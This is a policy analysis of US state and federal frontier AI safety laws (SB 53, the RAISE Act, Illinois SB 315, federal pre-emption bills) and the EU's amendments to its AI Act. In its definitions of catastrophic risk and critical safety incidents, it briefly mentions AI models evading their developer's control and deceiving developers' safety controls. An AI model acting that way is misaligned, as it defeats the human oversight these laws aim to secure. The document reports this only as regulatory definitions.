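The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. If the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, counted five Bay Area companies as large frontier developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

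Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
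- evade the control of its developer or user.

For a large developer with a new model, the law works like this:

1. The developer publishes a safety framework, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. It describes how the company decides whether a model is dangerously capable, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it manages risks from using its models internally.
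2. It must comply with this framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.
3. By the time it releases the model, it publishes a transparency report. The report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, gives the results and states how far outside evaluators took part.
4. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks from internal use.
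5. It reports any critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

A frontier developer with lower revenue only has to report incidents, follow the whistleblower rules and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses. All frontier developers must avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

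The first two steps give the law most of its force, because they turn a company's promise into a legal duty. If a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, it breaks the law by skipping the test. If it promises only to "consider" testing, it can lawfully skip the test. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a cautious lawyer might advise a developer to promise little.

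The July draft had two protections against vague plans. It required developers to describe their practices "in specific detail", and it required the auditor to report any passage too unclear for anyone to judge compliance. The enacted law has neither, but it does require developers to "comply with" their plans, which is firmer than the July draft's requirement to "implement" them.

Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to explain each redaction where they can and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask for the unredacted version, but SB 53 does not include that power.

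### Incidents and whistleblowers

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first occurs when someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk. The third is a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. The fourth occurs when a model uses deception against its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

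The late amendments narrowed this list. The July draft would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, and the first time a model crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds. As enacted, SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if someone is hurt. The EU's code of practice gives them five days to report such a theft even if nobody is hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that these thefts matter because someone who fully controls a stolen model can train away its safeguards.

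The amendments also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. The July draft covered models that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, while the enacted law covers cyberattacks only if a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. It therefore probably doesn't cover an attack in which a criminal gang closely directs the model.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that the company has broken the law, or that it poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed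 to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The July draft's whistleblower protections covered all employees, and also contractors, unpaid advisers and board members who worked on catastrophic risk. The draft would also have stopped developers from silencing the outside firms that assess their models. The enacted law gives none of this protection to an independent tester who finds a dangerous ability in a model. Employees whom SB 53 does not cover still have California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, including breaches of SB 53, but may not protect an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

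### Penalties

Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The July draft had a scale of maximum fines, with $10 million for the worst violations, which the final law replaced with a single maximum. Critics have complained that the Legislature cut the fine from $10 million, but this is true only of the worst violations.

| Violation | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
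|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no danger to life | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, or dangerous, but not both | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The final law raised the maximum fine for lesser violations and dropped a 30-day period in which a developer could have fixed a first minor violation without being fined. The actual fine depends on the violation's severity, so a late report would probably cost far less than $1 million. The change in penalties mainly helps a company that knowingly endangers people more than once, which is the company a legislature would most want to deter.

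Even the higher figure would have been small for these companies. The EU's ceiling is 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, so a company with revenue of $100 billion could owe $3 billion.

San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million fine for an incident with 50 victims comes to $20,000 a life. This calculation is a little unfair, since the fine is for breaking a duty to publish, report or comply, not for the deaths. SB 53 also leaves victims free to sue under other laws.

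SB 53's section on fines applies only to large frontier developers. A company with revenue below $500 million that trains a frontier model must publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

### How the three texts compare

| Dimension | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 10^26 operations, training cost above $100 million | 10^26 operations, revenue above $100 million | 10^26 operations, main duties above $500 million revenue |
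| Duty | Take reasonable care; withhold unreasonably risky models | Publish and implement a detailed safety plan | Publish and comply with a safety framework |
| Verification | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | Yearly independent audit from 2030 | No audit |
| Liability | Attorney general may seek damages for harm | No new liability for harm | No new liability for harm |
| Sanction | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $10,000 to $10 million | Up to $1 million |
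| Timing | From 2025 | From 2026 | From 2026 |
| Enforcement capacity | Attorney general, state agency and board of nine | Attorney general, with power to update scope | Attorney general and emergency office |

Developers' duties and liability shrank most between SB 1047 and the July draft of SB 53. The verification requirements weakened in the bill's last few weeks. The sanctions are harder to compare because SB 1047 allowed civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a fine for a missing document.

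The late amendments removed the main duties for developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, but extended the basic duties to developers below $100 million, whom the July draft had exempted. The expert group had advised against using company size as a test at all, because a small company can build a dangerous model. It gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

The scope of the final law is also harder to update. The July draft would have let the attorney general redefine which developers it covered. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations and the Legislature decides whether to act on them, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

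Enforcement may depend as much on funding as on legal powers. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), California's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, expected in August to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. It warned that it could not do the work without new funding. The September amendments sent the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services instead. The Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzed the final bill, repeated the department's earlier estimate and gave no figure for the emergency office.

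### Who asked for the late changes

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated 11 September, says the bill was narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and lists more than a dozen changes, including the end of the audits. The main opposition came from a group of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce. The two analyses quote enough of the group's letters to compare its requests with the final text.

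| Request from the business groups | Did the final law follow it? |
|---|---|
| Leave out models that merely "assist in" a cyberattack | Yes |
| Exclude harm from information that is already public | Yes |
| Require less detail about safety practices | Yes |
| Limit the attorney general's power to change the law's scope | Yes |
| Don't define contractors as employees | Yes, and it removed their protection too |
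| Stop requiring developers to justify redactions | No |
| Allow at least 60 days to correct a violation | No |
| Base coverage on a model's risk, not its developer's size | No |

The Legislature weakened protections for contractors more than the business groups had asked. The groups disliked the word "employee" but suggested a separate term, "covered person", that would have protected contractors as well.

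The match between the requests and the text doesn't show that the trade associations alone caused these changes. Wiener's spokesman, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in discussions. He said Anthropic had given technical help and Wiener had talked to TechNet, a trade association. When the reporter asked who had requested particular edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

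The removal of the audit requirement is the hardest change to trace, because the appropriations committee made it without giving a public reason. The committee oversees state spending, but developers would have paid the auditors, so removing the requirement would have saved the state little. The July draft had already addressed the shortage of qualified auditors, a fair concern in 2025, by delaying the requirement until 2030.

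### Where developers stood

Anthropic was the only frontier developer to support the bill publicly. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company wrote that SB 53 would formalise what it and several rivals already did. It also warned that without such a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Here the race to the bottom is among companies rather than jurisdictions, which makes competition a reason to regulate.

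OpenAI asked Newsom in August to treat a developer as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The enacted law contains a much narrower version. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet the state's incident-reporting requirements by following a federal rule that is substantially equivalent or stricter, but not by following the EU's code.

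Google took no public position. Meta set up a political fund to resist AI regulation in California, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed another, according to Transformer.

### Dilution or redesign?

Critics of SB 53 argue that the state dropped verification and left the law dependent on trusting developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law offers "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The same document quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". Before the final vote, Transformer similarly described the bill's enforcement as more "trust" than "verify".

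Defenders see SB 53 as a redesign. Woodside, whose organisation sponsored the bill, called it "evidence-generating policy". They argue that nobody yet knows which harms frontier models will cause or which precautions work best, so the state should first find out what developers do and what goes wrong, then write stricter rules. The sponsors also argued that the duties were light compared with what companies already did voluntarily. That limits the law's immediate effect, but a company can no longer quietly abandon a published commitment when a rival gets ahead. Published frameworks may also help victims. Transformer suggests that judges could use them to decide what counts as reasonable care, which would restore a little of the liability that Wiener gave up.

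The fullest defence came a year later in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may lock in ineffective rules, while those who wait for proof may leave society unprepared for serious harm. SB 53 is meant to reduce the dilemma by producing evidence while the technology develops. The paper calls the law a "critical first step" but argues that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure that the government learns of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

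Some of these writers had helped create the approach they were assessing. Cuéllar co-led the governor's expert group, and Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports. Cuéllar has since moved to Anthropic, which supported SB 53, and another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Their involvement makes their list of weaknesses more persuasive, because the list includes the problems that critics had raised in 2025.

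Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. The enacted text only modestly supports this. State officials receive incident reports and summaries of internal assessments, and the attorney general can sue, but SB 53 gives officials no right to test a model, see a redacted passage or send in an auditor. They would find it hard to catch a company that ran a poor test and summarised it honestly.

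The evidence-first argument is a good defence of the July draft because it explains why a state might ask for disclosure before it sets safety standards. It is a poor defence of the late amendments, which cut two sources of evidence. Audits would have shown whether developers follow their frameworks, and reports of stolen weights would have shown how often thefts happen. A Legislature that wanted evidence above all would have kept both. Bargaining with opponents explains the cuts better than any theory of regulation does.

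California probably could not have enacted liability provisions in SB 53. Newsom had vetoed a bill that contained them, his experts had not asked for them, and the Legislature had shown in 2024 that it lacked the votes to override him. The claim that California could not have enacted an audit requirement is much weaker. The privacy committee had approved one 10 to 0, the governor's own experts had called outside assessment essential, and the requirement would not have applied to any developer for more than four years. Newsom's office took part in the September discussions and may have objected in private, but nobody has produced evidence that he would have vetoed the bill over audits.

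Competitiveness played a part in the outcome, though opponents mostly argued about cost, vague definitions and trade secrets. The trade association Chamber of Progress warned that uncertainty could push AI development "out of state or abroad", but gave no example or estimate. At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, a Republican legislator, asked Wiener how anyone could know that the bill would not stifle innovation. He answered that safety helped innovation, because a disaster would lead lawmakers to react much more harshly, and he described his bill as "very light touch".

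By then the bill required so little of developers that a threat to leave California over it would have been hard to believe. The five companies it fully covered already published some form of safety policy and, as with SB 1047, moving to another state would not have exempted them. If fear of lost investment shaped the law, it did so mainly through the 2024 veto, from which Wiener learned what not to propose.

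The redesign also depends on lawmakers using the evidence. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish summaries of incidents without naming the companies. The Department of Technology's first advice on the law's scope is due by the same day. California's lawmakers began moving back towards stricter rules in the second half of 2026, before either date.

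## 2025 and 2026: New York, Illinois and federal pressure on state rules

Three months before California finished SB 53, New York's Legislature passed a much stricter bill. Governor Kathy Hochul then insisted on replacing most of it with California's wording. Illinois later followed the same model but added the independent audit that California had dropped. Meanwhile, President Trump and some members of Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all, which could have removed strict rules even where state lawmakers wanted to keep them.

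### What New York passed in June 2025

New York state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The state Senate passed it almost unanimously on 12 June 2025, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) was closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. It used SB 1047's thresholds for computing power and cost, and prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention.

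New York's bill would also have covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the computing power cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one to give it similar abilities at a fraction of the cost. Covering these models would have closed part of the gap that a compute threshold leaves for small but capable models.

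Developers would have had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. State officials could have asked to see almost everything a company had redacted from its published safety plan. A company would also have had to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours if the theft increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

By June, legislators had removed one strict provision from an earlier draft, a requirement for yearly independent audits. R Street Institute's coalition letter, *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, objected that the audits would delay new models and keep smaller developers out of the market, and warned of damage to New York's "vibrant and growing tech sector". The version that passed did not require audits, although the letter may not have been the reason.

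### What Hochul changed

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators promptly amend it. Hochul had a strong position because the RAISE Act would have died if she had not acted by the end of the year, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53 and treated it as her best offer. Legislators refused it, and the two sides compromised in time for her to sign the bill on 19 December 2025.

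She signed the promised amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the June text. The table compares the June text with the amendment published by the New York State Senate.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | As amended | Compared with California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | Revenue above $500 million | Same |
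| Release | Barred if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No bar | Same |
| Redacted parts of safety plans | Open to state officials on request | No right of access | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | Stricter |
| Theft of weights | Report if it increases the risk of critical harm | Report only if someone is hurt | Same |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Higher for repeat violations |
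| Oversight | Attorney general and homeland security division | Attorney general and a new office that can write rules | Stronger |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 | A year later |

The June text of New York's law would have barred developers from releasing a model they knew was unreasonably dangerous, and would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop violations. The amended law removed that bar and, like SB 53, lets the developer decide whether to release such a model.

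Replacing the spending test with a revenue test also exempts a start-up from the main duties if it spends heavily on training but does not yet earn much. Route Fifty notes that the original test would have covered foreign developers, such as Chinese companies, that tend to have lower revenue.

The sponsors won back some provisions. The amended law requires a developer to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred, whereas Hochul's first offer would have given it 15 days after confirming the incident. Safety plans must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each risk, while California's law only requires them to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers.

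New York's new office may be the sponsors' most important gain. It can add reporting requirements by regulation, including a requirement that developers send it their safety frameworks. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend changes to the scope of SB 53. New York's law has not yet taken effect, so it is unknown whether the office will use this power.

A few changes made the law broader than the June text. An incident now counts as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 casualties, instead of 100, and developers of frontier models must report incidents even if their revenue is below $500 million.

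### Why New York came down

In her approval message, Hochul complained that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This was a reasonable criticism of phrases such as "appropriate safeguards", but it cannot explain the reduction in fines from $30 million to $3 million, since the original amount was already specific.

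Her other stated aim was consistency with California. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a way to reduce "patchwork policy" for companies that operate in several states. Shared definitions save companies money because one safety framework can satisfy both states. But a stricter New York law could have used the same definitions and kept the release bar, and different maximum fines don't require companies to do anything differently. Alignment therefore better explains why New York copied California's format than why it copied so many of California's limits.

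Berman and Oberfield, lawyers in New York, attribute the softening to aggressive lobbying by technology companies. Gounardes wrote in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that the bill had passed despite millions of dollars in lobbying by large technology companies. Neither account describes a company threatening to leave New York. Hochul could lower the bill's requirements without such a threat because California had already given her an example of a law that the industry could accept.

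Hochul signed the June text only because legislators had agreed to replace it, so it is closer to a proposal than to a law anyone could rely on. That makes it an awkward baseline, but by that measure New York gave up more in a single negotiation than California did between the July 2025 draft of SB 53 and the final version.

### Illinois adds the audit

Both houses of the Illinois legislature passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, nearly unanimously in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. According to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*, legislators modelled it on the laws of New York and California, hoping to create a national standard.

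Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe a law that uses California's definitions of a large developer and a catastrophic risk, and New York's 72-hour deadline and penalties of $1 million and $3 million. From 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, examines its internal controls and explains any failures. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency.

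The technology industry was divided over the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. TechNet, a trade association that had also been involved in the talks over SB 53, told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to Capitol News Illinois. That concern is fair when an auditor has to judge whether a model is safe, but less so when the auditor checks whether a company ran the tests it promised to run.

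OpenAI supported Illinois's law, which requires yearly audits, although it had warned in 2024 that SB 1047, which also required them, would drive engineers out of California. Unlike SB 1047, Illinois's law does not bar any model's release and creates no new liability for harm, which suggests that OpenAI objected to those provisions more than to the audits. Its support also makes California's decision in August 2025 to drop audits look less necessary. However, Illinois had less reason than California to fear an exodus, because the leading developers are based in California.

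The Illinois audit will have effects well beyond the state because anyone will be able to read the published reports. New York's reporting deadline has a similar effect, since a developer that must report an incident there within 72 hours gains little by waiting 12 more days to tell California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created a de facto national standard. This is an example of the California effect among the states, although California no longer has the strictest rules.

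### Pre-emption as a second route to dilution

Congress can pass a law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. Suppose Congress required developers to report incidents within 30 days. If this were a minimum standard, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and states without a frontier law would gain a 30-day one. If the federal law overrode state rules instead, New York's deadline would also become 30 days, without a vote by the state legislature.

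A federal law that pre-empts state AI laws could be stricter than the laws it replaces. Pre-emption weakens protection most clearly when Congress overrides state rules and puts nothing in their place, as the House of Representatives voted to do in May 2025. Its budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. If it had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later.

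Supporters of the moratorium argued that dozens of conflicting laws would slow American companies while China caught up. State officials from both parties replied that Congress would be removing protections without providing any of its own. When Newsom signed SB 53, he similarly presented it as a way to protect Californians while "pressing the federal government to act on national standards", according to San Francisco Public Press.

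Trump tried another method on 11 December 2025, when he issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws that were too burdensome. He also threatened some states' federal broadband money. The order repeated the argument that a patchwork of state rules endangered American leadership in AI. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and Berman and Oberfield considered it an open question whether the lawsuits would succeed.

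The order has so far had little visible effect on the frontier laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and wrote that "the federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". Illinois passed its law the following spring despite the administration's opposition, and SB 53 remained in force. According to IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*, state representative Daniel Didech, who worked on the Illinois bill, said he would prefer a federal approach but AI was developing so fast that states "have had no choice but to step in".

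Some of the case against the state laws was inaccurate. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, complained that the RAISE Act required annual audits, a requirement legislators had removed before passing it. The office also quoted critics who called the Act a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime", a phrase R Street's coalition had used about the earlier draft. Its better argument was that New York was becoming a "de facto national regulator". A large market's rules do spread this way, and people elsewhere might reasonably object that they never elected New York's legislators.

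The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised, and a company can satisfy most of them with the same documents. Hochul brought New York's law into line with California's, which removed much of the conflict that supporters of pre-emption complained about.

### From a moratorium to a federal standard

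In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered federal rules in return, including duties to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that these duties closely followed the state laws.

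The lawyer Charlie Bullock judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its broad pre-emption made it harmful overall. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) also writes that the White House dealt with AI safety mainly by trying to block state laws until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and the model's hacking abilities alarmed officials.

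Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the pre-emption and introduced the frontier part of their draft in July as the FRONTIER Act. The bill required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo independent audits. It measured a developer's size by its spending on AI over three years, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). This test is closer to New York's original one than to California's. Obernolte said the bill would protect the public and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

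The July bill would still have overridden all three state frontier laws. It would have required an audit that SB 53 does not, but it would have barred California's Legislature from adding anything stricter. A fixed federal rule might be an improvement at first but become weak within a few years as models grow more capable.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic supported both SB 53 and the Illinois law, but it circulated a federal bill that would override them. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would replace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois but leave state laws on other subjects, such as child safety, in place. The bill would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

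The draft would require outside evaluators to assess developers, but the evaluators could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

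Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, but criticises it for giving the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for safe models. With state laws overridden, only Congress could have tightened the rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

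A company can support state laws and prefer a single federal one without contradicting itself. But this draft would have replaced state rules that legislatures can tighten with a federal rule that was hard to update. It would therefore have weakened protection over time, even if its first requirements had matched the states'.

### The position in December 2026

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, and none of them would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

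| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Control over release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent organisations | Government can block a model, but sets no binding safety standards | Remain |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developer needs approval first | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside companies | Model must meet federal standards, and government can block it | Remain |
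| Anthropic's leaked draft | Outside evaluators, who can certify themselves | Government must ask a court | Frontier laws overridden |

The SAFE AI Act draft is the strictest of the four. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, and it would let the government limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, is one of its three sponsors, which makes it the only bipartisan proposal. Obernolte is no longer formally attached to the FRONTIER Act.

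None of these proposals is law, and all of them must be reintroduced when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats won the midterm elections and will control that Congress, so a bare moratorium on state laws is unlikely to pass. Trump can still veto any bill that Congress passes.

The administration itself has moved towards stricter oversight. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. California had dropped this safeguard from SB 53, and Trump had ordered his officials to challenge burdensome state laws a year earlier. Hashim and colleagues also describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as effectively formalising what the administration already does.

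### A floor or a ceiling?

After the December deal, Bores argued that New York had proved "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", contrary to what some in the industry had claimed. New York's final law did go slightly further than California's, but the original bill had been much stricter. Legislators passed that bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, before Wiener had added any disclosure duties to SB 53. California's law therefore inspired the rewriting of the RAISE Act but not the original, although the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 describes it as having inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois.

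California may still have saved the RAISE Act by giving Hochul a tested compromise as an alternative to a veto. Newsom had no such lighter model when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Nobody can know whether Hochul would otherwise have rejected the bill or settled for something between the two texts.

Illinois used California's SB 53 as a minimum, adopting its definitions and adding an audit and a shorter deadline. But Illinois legislators voted in May 2026, a month after the Mythos announcement had changed the debate, so they might have passed stricter rules than SB 53's regardless of what California had done. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice became law.

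New York and Illinois require at least as much disclosure from large developers as California's SB 53 does, and both give them less time to report incidents. But neither state goes further than SB 53 in requiring developers to make their models safe, and neither bars the release of an unreasonably dangerous model. New York's Legislature had voted for a stricter law that included such a bar, but the state dropped it to match California's lighter law.

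## November 2025 to July 2026: the EU amends the AI Act

In July 2025 the Commission refused to "stop the clock" on the AI Act. Four months later it proposed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, and in July 2026 the EU postponed them through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation made the first major amendments to the Act, delaying or loosening many rules for particular uses of AI but leaving the duties for general-purpose models almost unchanged.

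### Draghi calls for a pause

The AI Act regulates models separately from the products built on them. Its high-risk rules apply to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants, whoever made the model inside. They cover two groups:

- Stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and the administration of justice. The rules for these were due to begin on 2 August 2026.
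- AI systems in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The rules for these were due to begin on 2 August 2027.

A company that sells a high-risk system must check the quality of its training data, document how the system works, make human oversight possible and show that the system is robust.

On 16 September 2025, a year after his report on competitiveness, Mario Draghi asked the Commission to pause this stage of the Act "until we better understand the drawbacks". Kroet reported that businesses had repeatedly made the same demand. But in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) did not ask to pause the frontier rules. He thought the codes of practice, which most major developers had signed, and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities".

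He wanted regulators to assess AI after release, "judging models by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks", which could have affected frontier models. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the first demonstration of the risk could be an attack. The EU did not adopt the idea for general-purpose models.

Draghi's speech added prominent support for the pause, but it cannot have started the process. The Commission had been consulting on simpler digital rules since April 2025, and it opened its call for evidence on the digital package the day he spoke.

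### From the proposal to the law

In early November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the problem was a lack of technical standards. Kroet reported that she wanted legal certainty for companies "when we don't have the standards in place". The Commission published its proposal on 19 November.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the arrival of those standards. Once the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, companies would have had a transition period before the rules applied. The rules would have applied from a final date even if the standards were still missing.

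The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then negotiated over the text. They had expected to agree in late April 2026 but were still divided over products covered by EU safety law, according to Mondaq's *Digital omnibus on AI*. *EU AI Act omnibus reprieve comes with new teeth* (2026) reports that they reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council adopted it on 29 June.

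The Official Journal published the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have begun to apply. If the legislators had missed that deadline, companies would have had to follow rules that the EU was widely expected to postpone.

The Commission could have avoided this rush. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the Commission could have proposed a separate amendment to the start dates, which the legislators might have passed within a couple of months. Instead, it put the delay in a bill with dozens of other changes, some of them disputed.

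| Provision | Proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk rules | After the Commission confirms that standards or other support are ready, with a final date | Fixed dates |
| Machinery | Stays directly under the AI Act | Moves to separate machinery law |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments encourage it and companies lose their duty | Companies must support it but need not reach a set level |
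| Register of systems that companies consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Companies no longer have to register | Companies must register but give fewer details |
| Extra time to mark AI-generated content | Six months for existing systems | Four months for existing systems |
| Sexual deepfakes | No new ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

The legislators therefore made the Commission's proposal stricter in several places. For example, a company that decides its hiring software is exempt because it performs only a minor preparatory task must register that decision. Without this requirement, regulators and the public would have difficulty finding companies that had wrongly exempted themselves.

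### What the delay does

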